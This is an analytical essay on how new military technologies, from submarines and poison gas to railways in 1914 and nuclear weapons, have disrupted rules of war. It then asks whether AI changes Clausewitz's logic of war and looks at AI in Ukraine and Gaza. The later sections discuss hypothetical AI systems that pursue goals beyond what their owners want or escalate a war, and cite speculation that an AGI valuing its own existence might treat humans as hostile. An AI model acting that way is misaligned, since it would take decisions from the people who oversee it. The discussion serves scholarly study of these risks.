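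Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, but not all of it. The United States did not use gas against Japan even late in the war, when Japan had little ability to respond.

### Why the limit on gas held and the others did not

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany wanted to keep limits on submarines, bombing and gas, and considered all three militarily important. Accidents tested each limit. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) tries to explain why some led to escalation while governments disregarded others.

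Legro starts with three existing theories. The first is Clausewitz's idea of friction, the confusion and chance of battle, which suggests that accidents will do most harm where operations are complex and information is poor. The second is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Each side then escalates for fear that the other is about to. Legro illustrates this with the legend of King Arthur's last battle, in which a soldier at a peace parley draws his sword to kill a snake and two suspicious armies start fighting. The third is that all military organisations want freedom of action and prefer to attack, so they can be expected to push against every limit.

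Legro argues that none of the three predicts what happened. His own explanation is that each armed service has a culture, a set of beliefs about the best way to fight. When a forbidden weapon suits that culture, officers treat an accident as a deliberate enemy act, publicise it and point out the advantages of responding. When the weapon does not suit it, they accept that the event was an accident, suppress information that might inflame opinion, and reassure the enemy.

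The history fits this fairly well. German submarine officers had spent years preparing to attack merchant ships, while the Royal Navy still focused mainly on battleships. The Royal Air Force had justified being a separate service by promising to win wars through bombing. Few officers in either army liked gas, which was awkward to handle and slowed the mobile operations they wanted. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Dozens of people died of gas poisoning, but the Allies concealed the cause and neither side began using gas.

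Culture also helps explain choices that revulsion alone does not. Legro observes that the Allies in the Pacific came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some still thought using gas for the same purpose was illegitimate.

The comparison covers only two countries and three weapons, and culture is hard to separate from usefulness. German naval officers may have liked submarines because Germany could not match the British surface fleet, in which case geography would explain much of their preference. Legro is also explaining how accidents spread, and says they were not always the main cause of escalation. Even so, the comparison counts against the theory that the type of weapon alone determines whether countries hold back, because gas was as well known as submarines and bombing, and Britain and Germany were equally ready to use it. It also counts against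 relying on law alone, since the submarine protocol was at least as clear as the ban on gas. Legro concludes that hotlines and locks on weapons are not enough to prevent unwanted escalation, and that political leaders must also know what their armed forces believe about how to fight.

### Railways and the crisis of July 1914

All three of those limits concerned how to fight a war already under way, while railways bear more directly on how wars start. No treaty governed mobilisation (calling up reserves and moving them to the frontier), but governments had come to expect that a state could take military measures in a crisis without going to war. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) gives an example. In autumn 1912, during the First Balkan War, Russia added 350,000 men to its standing army by keeping its oldest conscripts in uniform. By early 1913, European armies had nearly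 750,000 more men than normal, but the great powers were still at peace.

Railways let armies move faster but made their plans more rigid. The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation* describes how each unit had to board a particular train at a particular hour, and how planners ruled out changes once mobilisation began because one late train could delay many others. The historian A. J. P. Taylor therefore called 1914 a "war by timetable". In this account, no government could let a rival get ahead, and none could stop mobilising once it had started. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* presents the counterargument that Europe's alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst.

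Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, puts more weight on what leaders believed about technology. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. Defenders could bring up reserves by train, while attackers had to walk once they passed the end of their own working track. But European generals believed that attack had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that better guns favoured the attacker. If 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders each fire one bullet a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more. If both sides' guns fire ten times as fast, the attackers fire 10,000 more. Foch left out that the defenders are in trenches and the attackers are crossing open ground.

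Van Evera argues that leaders who think attack is easy have more reason to expand, to move first in a crisis, and to fight now if they expect to be weaker later. He argues that they also take greater diplomatic risks and keep more secrets. He finds many signs of this in July 1914. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, warned Austria that every hour made things worse. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, seems to have thought that his country could mobilise in secret, until the German ambassador arrived at the ministry with one of the red posters announcing the mobilisation.

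The German plan was the most dangerous because it depended on capturing the Belgian fortress of Liège, with its railway tunnels and bridges intact, before the Belgians could prepare. Germany therefore had to attack almost as soon as it mobilised, whereas Russia could mobilise and still wait at the frontier. The German army had kept the Liège attack so secret that, by most accounts, even the chancellor learned of it only on 31 July. Russian leaders therefore could not have known how close they were to setting off a German attack.

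Some of Van Evera's evidence points the other way. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought that Germany could mobilise two or three days after Russia and still finish first, though at other times he favoured moving early. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, uses newer evidence to reject the whole account. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, expected it to be long and bloody, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. Jack Snyder, a political scientist, replied to Lieber in Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

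Part of the disagreement concerns the difference between a pre-emptive attack, which forestalls a strike that seems imminent, and a preventive attack, which forestalls a later loss of relative power. The timetable theory depends on pre-emption, but much of the evidence about Germany fits prevention. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) quotes the former chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled the generals saying that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

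Historians still disagree about whether military plans overwhelmed diplomacy in 1914. In the scholarly forum *New Light on 1914* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg doubts that they did, because the continental governments had given remarkably little thought to what a settlement might look like. But he also thinks German generals were reacting to preparations that Russia had secretly begun in late July, and he finds preventive thinking in France and Russia as well as Germany. Dale Copeland replies that only Germany preferred a continental war to a limited one against Serbia, so the exact order of mobilisations is a distraction. Each consensus on the war's origins has proved "fragile and short-lived", according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*.

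Whoever is right about intentions and timetables, railways also shifted the expected military balance. In 1913 France and Russia agreed on a railway programme that would let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917 or 1918. Stevenson argues that German and Austrian leaders saw their position getting worse, and that this helped lead them first to risk war and then to accept it. The programme required no new technology, and Stevenson thinks new weapons contributed little to the arms race on land, which was mainly about training more men. In *The Great Train Race*, Mitchell (1992) similarly concludes that railways sped up the competition between France and Germany but did not lead directly to war.

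Shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a popular history along the lines of the timetable theory. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but of considerable value during the crisis.

### Nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1972

The atomic bombings of August 1945 broke no limit that was still being observed. American bombers had already burned most of Japan's large cities, and many officials saw the new weapon as a more efficient way to do the same thing. That view lasted for years. A secret policy paper President Eisenhower approved in 1953 called nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". His administration seriously considered using them to end the Korean War, and in the Berlin crisis of 1961 advisers gave President Kennedy a four-phase plan that ended in general nuclear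 war, as *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) recounts. By then the army had nuclear artillery shells and was about to receive a nuclear weapon small enough for a few soldiers to fire from a jeep.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation for this. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and little ability to hit the United States during the Korean War, and North Vietnam never had one. If fear of retaliation fully explained this restraint, American leaders should have felt much freer to use nuclear weapons in those years than they did. Tannenwald attributes the restraint to a taboo, which she describes in an interview with SGI Quarterly as a normative prohibition that has developed since 1945.

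Tannenwald's 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* follows American decisions about using nuclear weapons through four cases: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 there was no taboo. During the Korean War, leaders worried about public opinion and allied governments, and some resented the constraint. By 1991 hardly any senior official treated nuclear use as a real option. A taboo would produce this sequence if leaders obeyed it at first to avoid a backlash and later because they had stopped thinking of nuclear weapons as usable.

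There is a simpler explanation for non-use. Tannenwald acknowledges that rationalists could say nuclear weapons are so destructive, and defence against them so hopeless, that a convention against using them is obviously sensible, and that it also suits the strongest nuclear states. There were practical reasons for restraint too. In Korea the American stockpile was small, good targets were scarce, and commanders wanted to save bombs for a possible war in Europe. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage in Vietnam and might leave American bases open to nuclear attack in return. So the record shows that deterrence alone cannot explain non-use, but not how much of the rest is due to moral feeling.

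While this expectation was forming, some new delivery systems were strengthening crisis stability and others were weakening it. Missile submarines, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960, made its ability to retaliate much more secure. The Soviet Union took longer to secure its own. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, describes the Soviet long-range force in 1962 as small and very vulnerable to attack, but by the end of the decade it was roughly as large as the American force and much harder to destroy.

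Multiple warheads had the opposite effect. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying a silo. Sending two warheads to each silo raises the chance to 91 percent if they succeed or fail independently. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker using two per silo can target only 500 silos. It destroys about 455 missiles, leaving the victim with 545 and itself with none.

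If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos using 667 missiles. The victim is left with about 90 missiles, and the attacker still has 333. Firing first now brings a large advantage, even though neither side has built more missiles or become more hostile. Submarines limited the danger in practice, because neither side could destroy the other's submarines along with its silos.

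The United States developed missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm the defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. In 1972 the two governments limited missile defences to two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. The limits came 27 years after Hiroshima but before either country had built a nationwide system. An accompanying agreement capped the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying multiple warheads in 1970 and was well ahead, so it had little wish to give them up. The Soviet Union caught up within a few years, which left American silos more exposed. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreements, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such weapons would be like.

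### What the cases support

| Technology | Accepted before | What it changed | What followed | Time to a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Stop, search and rescue before sinking | Compliance put the attacker at risk | Sinking on sight in both world wars | 22 years, to 1936; collapsed by 1940 |
| Bombers | No attacks on undefended towns | Cities far from the front came within reach | Brief restraint, then mass bombing of cities | 66 years, from first use to 1977 |
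| Poison gas | No gas shells or poison | Gas could be released without shells | Wide use from 1915, little on Second World War battlefields | 10 years, to 1925 |
| Railways | Military measures could stop short of war | Delay seemed more costly | War in 1914, for disputed reasons | None formed |
| Nuclear weapons | No separate limit in 1945 | One bomb could destroy a city | No use in war after 1945 | Gradual taboo; limits on missile defence after 27 years |

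New military technologies have often disrupted accepted rules. Governments broke existing rules when they used submarines, bombers and gas, but they restored the rule against gas fairly quickly and mostly kept it in the Second World War. They also eventually came to expect more restraint in the use of nuclear weapons than they had in 1945. Missile submarines made the nuclear rivalry more stable, although putting multiple warheads on each missile made it more dangerous.

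The cases give less support to the final step of the argument, that a new weapon makes war more likely. Submarines, bombers and gas worsened wars that had begun for other reasons, though submarines also helped bring the United States into the First World War. Only railways and nuclear weapons provide much evidence about whether new technologies start wars. Historians dispute the part railways played, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly.

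These five are also a biased sample, because people tend to remember technologies associated with disasters. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new military technologies upset accepted rules, and that 15 of those 20 become famous but only 4 of the other 80 do. Then 15 of the 19 famous technologies, or 79 percent, would have upset accepted rules, although the true rate was 20 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the bias could easily be large. Writing on AI also relies heavily on one famous case, nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, including Cold War rivalry and arms control.

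Stevenson shows that a less famous arms race, between 1886 and 1895, ended in a fairly stable balance, although diplomatic tension was high and governments were passing one army bill after another. In those years the armies of France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Britain all adopted repeating rifles with smokeless powder, which could fire further and faster without giving away the shooter's position. Stevenson compares this race with the ones before the wars of 1870 and 1914. New weapons were central in the 1860s, played some part in the 1880s and counted for little after 1910, so their importance does not distinguish the races that ended in war from the one that did not. In both 1870 and 1914, leaders thought that the balance of power was about to turn against them and that it was better to fight soon.

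The nuclear case may be biased in the other direction. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in a general nuclear war, few historians would be left to study it, and they would not credit missile submarines with keeping the peace. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it is consistent with either strong stability or luck.

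## Clausewitz's grammar and logic of war, and whether AI changes them

In 1870 and 1914, leaders judged whether time was against them. A technology that changed only how armies fight would not affect such judgements, but one used to make them might. Writers on military AI usually discuss this difference in terms borrowed from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general whose unfinished book *On War* was published in 1832, the year after his death.

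### A comparison that Clausewitz made once

In Book VIII, chapter 6B of *On War*, Clausewitz argues that political relations between governments continue throughout a war, and that fighting is another way of conducting them, much like speech or writing. He then writes of war: "Its grammar, indeed, may be its own, but not its logic."

The grammar of war is the working rules of fighting, which depend on weapons, organisation and terrain. An army needs food and a way across rivers, whatever it is fighting for. The logic of war is the political purpose it serves. A general may know how to take a city without knowing whether the city is worth going to war for.

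In *Logic and Grammar*, an essay written at the Australian War College, Saunders explains that two of Clausewitz's terms can mislead modern readers. The German word *Politik* means both policy, a government's chosen course, and politics, the wider contest that produces such choices. Clausewitz also used "strategy" more narrowly than people do now, so he placed it within the grammar of war and held that only policy supplied the logic.

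Clausewitz used the comparison only once, as Echevarria points out in *Does War Have its Own Logic After All?* (2013), yet it has become shorthand for the rule that military aims should serve political ones. Echevarria doubts that war reliably works this way. He quotes the historian Russell Weigley, who thought that twentieth-century wars generated their own politics and purposes. He also finds Bernard Brodie and other Cold War strategists inconsistent, because they denied that war had its own logic but urged governments to control it tightly in case it escalated towards military victory for its own sake.

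Echevarria draws his evidence from American policy in the Second World War. President Roosevelt kept to a plan to defeat Germany first, although the public was angrier with Japan, because losing Britain or the Soviet Union would have made Europe much harder to retake. He invaded North Africa in 1942 because Allied forces were not ready to cross the English Channel. At Yalta in 1945, by Echevarria's account, he put immediate military needs ahead of long-term national interests. Politics sometimes came first, as in the Doolittle air raid on Japan in April 1942, which achieved little militarily but gave Roosevelt the retaliation he badly wanted.

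Most of this shows that military means limit what a government can sensibly want, which Clausewitz accepted. He suggested that the commander-in-chief should sit in the cabinet so that ministers could fit their policy to what war could do. Roosevelt, moreover, still made the choices. Germany in 1914 supports Echevarria better, because the army's secret plan to seize Liège had settled a political question before the chancellor, by most accounts, knew about it. Clausewitz's sentence is therefore more useful as a reason to ask who set the purpose of each war than as a law that holds for all wars.

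### Nature, character and a change of grammar

Military writers often merge this comparison with a later distinction between war's nature, which never changes, and its character, which changes all the time. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, gives the usual version. By nature, war is a violent continuation of politics, is always subject to friction, and always combines popular passion, chance and political reason, which Clausewitz called a trinity. Its character is the form it takes in a particular period with particular weapons. On Echevarria's reading, however, Clausewitz himself thought that war's nature changes as political systems do.

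The two distinctions can lead to different conclusions about whether AI changes war. Suppose two governments settled a border dispute through a battle between robots in an empty desert, and nobody was hurt. The logic would be the same, because each government would still be using force to get its way. But Strachan (2026), in *War and Technology*, holds that an activity without killing and wounding is not war, so war's nature would have changed. Suppose instead that software chose a state's war aims and human soldiers fought for them. The violence and most of the grammar would be familiar, but the logic would now come from software. Software that chose war aims would affect strategic stability far more than bloodless battles would, because deterrence has to work on whoever or whatever makes the decisions.

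The grammar of war can change greatly without changing its logic. Before the First World War, generals expected to win by bringing their main force to a decisive battle. But by 1914 rifles could kill at 2,000 metres and artillery at 6,000, and trenches allowed far fewer men to hold ground. Within months the armies faced each other along a 700-kilometre front, and commanders had to work out new rules for attacking it, but the war's political purposes survived. Saunders cites the historian William Philpott, who found that people soon lost enthusiasm for the kind of war they were in but not for its aims.

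Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* (2026), an opinion piece by an American army officer, argues that military robots will change the grammar of war only if armed forces rebuild their doctrine, supply systems and command structures around them. Replacing soldiers at the front with machines may just move the risk to the bases where operators and mechanics work. The article judges that recent wars have come close to such a change but not reached it. It also recalls that many analysts declared a revolution after the 1991 Gulf War, crediting satellites and precision weapons for a victory that owed much to good supply lines, limited aims and a weak opponent.

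Strachan similarly finds that new weapons have usually changed war gradually, because armies must combine them with old equipment and because enemies adapt. He allows three possible exceptions: the use of nuclear weapons, software that links all of a country's forces into one system, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most kinds of thinking.

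### Payne's case that AI goes deeper than nuclear weapons

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, makes the best-known argument that AI could change more than the grammar of war. His *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) begins with earlier inventions such as gunpowder, steam power and the tank. These changed how people fought, and often their societies, but humans still decided when to threaten, attack and stop.

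Payne thinks this was true even of nuclear weapons. Brodie reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete, but Payne disagrees. The political scientist Robert Jervis had a stronger case that nuclear weapons were revolutionary, since for the first time the side losing a war could still destroy the winner. Payne accepts that this made punishment far more important relative to defence. But leaders still had to judge an opponent's resolve, make their threats believable and act on poor information, as they always had.

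Payne thinks AI is different because it can make or shape those decisions without a human mind. It has no body and no upbringing among other people, so it does not feel fear or injured pride. People often discover what they want from a war, and how badly, only after it starts. An insult to a country's prestige can suddenly change its aims, and a machine following earlier instructions might not adjust. The machine might also keep pursuing a goal when most people would consider the result good enough.

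Payne therefore thinks the main danger is that a machine may solve a problem differently from how the people who set it would have, given the same speed and precision. Even a perfectly obedient system would need to determine whether to serve what its masters wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what they are likely to want later. Clausewitz thought that real wars stay limited partly because the two sides want limited things. If a machine misjudges what its own side wants, the war may not stay limited. Payne concludes that AI could change strategy more radically than nuclear weapons did.

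He also claims that AI favours the attacker. One reason is that attackers choose when to strike, and a fast enough system might win before the defence can respond. The other is psychological. People tend to be loss averse, meaning they mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so defenders usually fight harder for a province than attackers do.

An example with invented numbers shows what removing this tendency would do. Suppose a province is worth 100 to each side, and both sides count every loss, including losses from fighting, at double its value. The attacker will accept fighting losses of up to 50, because those feel like 100. The defender will accept up to 100, because those feel like 200, and so does losing the province. If machines weigh gains and losses equally, the attacker will accept up to 100, twice as much as before, while the defender's limit will stay at 100.

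This helps the attacker, but only by removing an advantage the defender had. The rest of Payne's claim depends on speed, and he concedes that defenders can use fast systems too. Strachan thinks the newest technologies have so far helped the defence in Ukraine.

Loss aversion can also cause wars. Payne notes that people gamble more when they are losing than when they are winning, and leaders who feared decline in 1870 and 1914 may have gambled for this reason. An adviser without this tendency might have recommended waiting. But a government can choose preventive war through calculation alone. Payne does not show which effect would be larger.

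Payne's premise has weakened since 2018, when the leading examples of AI were programs that played games such as Go. The general-purpose models of 2026 learn largely from human writing, which is full of honour, fear and revenge. Whether or not they feel anything, they can reproduce the reasoning of a leader who feels insulted, and sometimes human biases too. An AI adviser is therefore less alien than Payne expected, but this also makes it harder to predict which human habits it will show in a crisis. Payne has since tested such models in simulated crises.

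### What the Cuban missile crisis supports

Payne bases much of his case for the value of human emotion on the nuclear crises over Berlin and Cuba. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites, but he chose a naval blockade. After 13 days Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

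Before the crisis, some American strategists had used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to plan how a government might raise the pressure on an opponent in deliberate steps. In the recordings of Kennedy's meetings, Payne instead finds people feeling their way through confusion and fear, and concludes that human psychology is not necessarily a weakness in strategy. Game theory never took the emotion out of such decisions, but Payne thinks AI will, and that this may be its greatest risk.

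The Cuban missile crisis illustrates this argument. Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a spy plane, the United States would attack the missile battery responsible. On 27 October, a Soviet missile destroyed a plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy put off the reprisal, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba. An AI system instructed to protect American credibility might have carried out the attack.

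But fear also made matters worse on the same day. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its exhausted captain believed that war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. The crisis is good evidence that emotion shaped what happened, but not that it reduced the danger. Payne argues only that there is no reason to assume a machine would make better decisions, not that human decisions are always better.

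Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, draws a different lesson from 1962. Nuclear weapons raised the stakes so much that human judgement and morality mattered more, and Alloui-Cros expects AI to have the same effect. The comparison works only if AI leaves the decisions to people, as nuclear weapons did, and Payne disputes that it does.

### Whether a machine could command

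Payne's argument matters much less if no one can rely on machines to do strategy. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machine learning uses the wrong kind of reasoning for command. It works by induction, which generalises from many examples, as when software that has processed thousands of photographs of tanks recognises another one. Command, they say, needs abduction, which means finding the best explanation for a few facts that may be unlike anything seen before. For example, if enemy bridging equipment has moved north and the radios have gone quiet, a general must decide whether to expect an attack, a feint or nothing. Hunter and Bowen think that no amount of data or computing power will turn induction into abduction.

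The general-purpose models of 2026 have weakened this objection more than any other. They regularly find the causes of faults in programs they have never processed, which is abduction if judged by results. The models may still be generalising from the many human explanations in their training data, as a defender of the argument could reply, but then we can no longer use the distinction between induction and abduction to predict what machines will be unable to do.

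Command still differs from programming in that an engineer can test an explanation for a fault by running the program again, while a general usually gets only one chance to test a theory about an enemy's intentions, against an opponent who is trying to make it fail.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay's objection has lasted better. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he divides decisions into data, prediction, judgement and action, and argues that machine learning makes only prediction easier. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but the decision to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Businesses can supply good data and clear judgement because they operate within stable laws, shared technical standards and fairly settled goals, all of which war disrupts.

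The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up eight conditions under which machine learning works well, and Lindsay compares war with them. A suitable task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, comes with many recorded examples, gives clear feedback on a clear goal, and tolerates some error. It does not change quickly, and it does not require detailed explanations, physical dexterity or long chains of reasoning that depend on common sense. Lindsay finds that only the tolerance for error seems easier to meet in war, though not in a hostage rescue or the handling of nuclear weapons.

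Several of these conditions matter less now that general-purpose models can reason at length, draw on wide background knowledge and attempt tasks without a large set of examples for each one. But these models do not remove the political difficulties. The aims of a war are often vague and disputed, and they change as the war goes on, so people may not agree on what a system should try to achieve. The enemy also keeps changing the problem, for instance by corrupting the system's data or fighting in places and ways its designers did not foresee.

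Testing also remains difficult. Lindsay revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, which programmers had sometimes made after flying to navy ships by helicopter. A nuclear war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs, and nobody could rehearse it realistically beforehand. Any AI system meant for a nuclear crisis would face the same limits, however well it performs elsewhere.

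Lindsay expects AI to be most useful in the parts of war that most resemble civilian office work, such as logistics, personnel and some intelligence analysis. That was a reasonable forecast, but his joke that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away looks less plausible after the fighting of the 2020s.

Lindsay also doubts that robots can do everything that soldiers do for a government. A war settles a dispute partly by revealing how much each side is willing to suffer. A state that fights with machines shows that it can kill, but not that it will accept deaths of its own. An opponent who wants to find out may attack civilians, spread the war to places without robots or simply keep fighting. Lindsay therefore fears that winning battles with fewer casualties could lead to longer wars. The effect may be smaller than he suggests, because fighting with machines also causes hardship.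 According to Global Security Review, public debate will probably shift from casualties to debt, lost equipment and shortages of computer chips. A government that kept fighting despite those problems would show some resolve.

### Whether war stays political whoever fights it

Even if a machine could command well, humans might still control the logic of war. Alloui-Cros regards AI as a tool that frees strategists to concentrate on politics and psychology, and takes chess as the model. Grandmasters learned new ways of playing from the program AlphaZero. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs working with computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because the amateurs managed the partnership better. Alloui-Cros argues that war is about dissent, morale and the will to resist, which AI cannot grasp.

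The conclusion assumes that people will remain in control and can reject the machine's advice. Chess gives some reason to doubt this. Chess programs became so strong that a human partner could add very little, and a player who overruled one was usually making a mistake. War has no agreed score, so human contributions should remain useful there for longer, though probably for the shortest time in tasks whose results are easiest to measure.

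Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, accepts Alloui-Cros's conclusion for the AI of the time but not for a conscious AGI far more intelligent than people. Such a system's nearly perfect information and calculation would reduce the role of chance in war, and it might act so quickly that policy would have little influence once fighting began. Unexpectedly, Compagnoni suggests that passion might be the element of Clausewitz's trinity most likely to survive, because a system that valued its own existence highly enough might treat any human activity as hostile. A war between two such systems might be so unlike human war that it would need another name.

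This argument depends less on consciousness than on intelligence and speed. Compagnoni recognises that a system with no awareness could still draw its owners into rapid escalation if each side knew that the other's machine would attack relentlessly.

Compagnoni also considers a more hopeful possibility, "war by algebra", in which two sides compare their strengths and accept the result without fighting. Clausewitz dismissed this because he thought human passion made it impossible. But two perfectly rational commanders might manage it, perhaps by each destroying the forces it calculated it would have lost by fighting.

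A simple bargaining model shows what this would take. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both sides' systems calculate that A has a 70 percent chance of winning, A can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, and B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80 is then better for both than fighting. But suppose B's system calculates that B has a 60 percent chance of winning. B now expects 50 from a war while A still expects 60, so no division of the territory can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

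War by algebra requires the two systems' estimates to match, and great intelligence does not guarantee that. Each side knows things about its own forces that it cannot reveal without weakening them, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Uncertainty about whose AI is better would add to the disagreement. Even if the estimates matched, the weaker state might refuse a settlement because it expected the stronger one to make more demands later.

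Machines could also change the logic of war by removing people from it. De Roucy-Rochegonde quotes a 1970 warning by the philosopher Hannah Arendt that an army of robots might let one man destroy anyone he liked at the press of a button. Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, and the reluctance of soldiers, families and voters has restrained war. Payne thinks the overall effect of losing that restraint is unclear. Cautious states might start wars they would once have avoided, but aggressors might hold back because those states had become more willing to intervene.

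### AI in the decision to go to war

Most of this debate concerns AI on the battlefield or in a general's headquarters. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, examine the earlier decision whether to go to war, and argue that existing technology could affect it in two ways. Automated systems might in effect start a war, for example when a defence system responds to a cyberattack or when underwater drones from two navies react to each other. Or leaders might make the decision themselves with the help of a decision-support system.

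Erskine and Miller call this development imminent and inevitable, but concede that it remains speculative. They point to the spread of AI advice in courts, hospitals and aviation, to the fear of falling behind rivals, and to reports that the American military has tested tools for predicting Taliban attacks. Intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse the information that leaders receive. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI will inform these decisions, but little yet about how much weight leaders will give it.

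Erskine and Miller note that even if people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, AI could affect that decision by informing the leader who makes it or by changing the balance between nuclear forces.

Erskine and Miller worry most that leaders may mistake the output of language models for the product of careful thought, because the models imitate human expression so well. Leaders may then defer to the models or hand over decisions that they should make themselves. Erskine and Miller insist that the models only predict which symbol is likely to come next and have no understanding or judgement. This underrates what models can do in 2026, especially on problems whose answers people can check, but the warning about trust does not depend on that claim. A leader cannot check a prediction that a rival will attack on Thursday, and a model's success on other problems may make the prediction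 more persuasive than it should be.

In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the AI company Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that the company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability, and asks whether war can still be a continuation of policy if governments need their suppliers' consent. "Veto" seems too strong, since a government can turn to other suppliers and can punish a company that refuses, as the US government did. But Erskine and Miller also think that reliance on private models is starting to complicate the state's control of force.

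Requiring a human to make the final decision may offer less protection than it appears to. Strachan asks how a commander would feel about overruling an AGI whose analysis supported a different choice, and adds that human approval could lead to slower and worse decisions. A president would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Roosevelt's generals influenced his policy by telling him what his forces could do, and an AI system could similarly influence a leader without any authority to decide. It might give a precise estimate of the chance of destroying a rival's missiles but only a vague one of how allies would react, and a leader under pressure is likely to give the precise estimate more weight.

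Governments have written very few rules about such advice. Erskine and Miller say this is partly because leaders would use it in secret meetings, and partly because officials do not think of advisory software as a weapon.

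## What AI has changed in the wars of the 2020s

Armed forces already use AI to fight, whatever part it comes to play in decisions to go to war. Most of the evidence on whether it has changed the grammar of war, or the working rules of fighting, comes from three wars: Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Israel's campaign in Gaza, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Most of this evidence comes from armed forces, their suppliers and unnamed officers.

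### Ukraine: drones that steer themselves at the end

A typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter carrying an explosive. A pilot in video goggles watches its camera feed and flies it into the target. Jamming often cuts the feed just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the defenders' jammers. With onboard guidance software, the pilot can mark a vehicle on the screen before the link fails. The software then compares each camera frame with the one before to keep steering the drone towards that vehicle.

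With this kind of guidance, a person chooses the target before the software takes over. Software that finds targets by itself does less well. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Ukrainian manufacturers interviewed for the same article leave the final decision to a person. Companies rarely understate what their products can do, so the admission is fairly credible, though it comes from only a few firms.

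In testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's chief AI officer presents Ukraine as the model for cheap drone warfare (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Stanley puts production in Ukraine at millions of drones a year, many costing less than $1,000. It is unclear how many of them have onboard guidance.

Technologies other than AI explain more of what has changed at the front. Many drones now trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and cannot be jammed, so their pilots stay connected without help from AI. Reconnaissance drones watch the ground almost constantly, and satellites show movements further back. Tanks that gather for an attack are likely to come under fire within minutes, so both armies spread out and advance in small groups. Human pilots flying cheap drones brought about most of this change in how war is fought.

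### Gaza: software that recommends targets

The best-documented use of AI in Gaza was in choosing what to bomb. A system called Habsora, or the Gospel, combines surveillance data and recommends buildings to strike. An analyst reviews the recommendation, and an officer approves the attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day.

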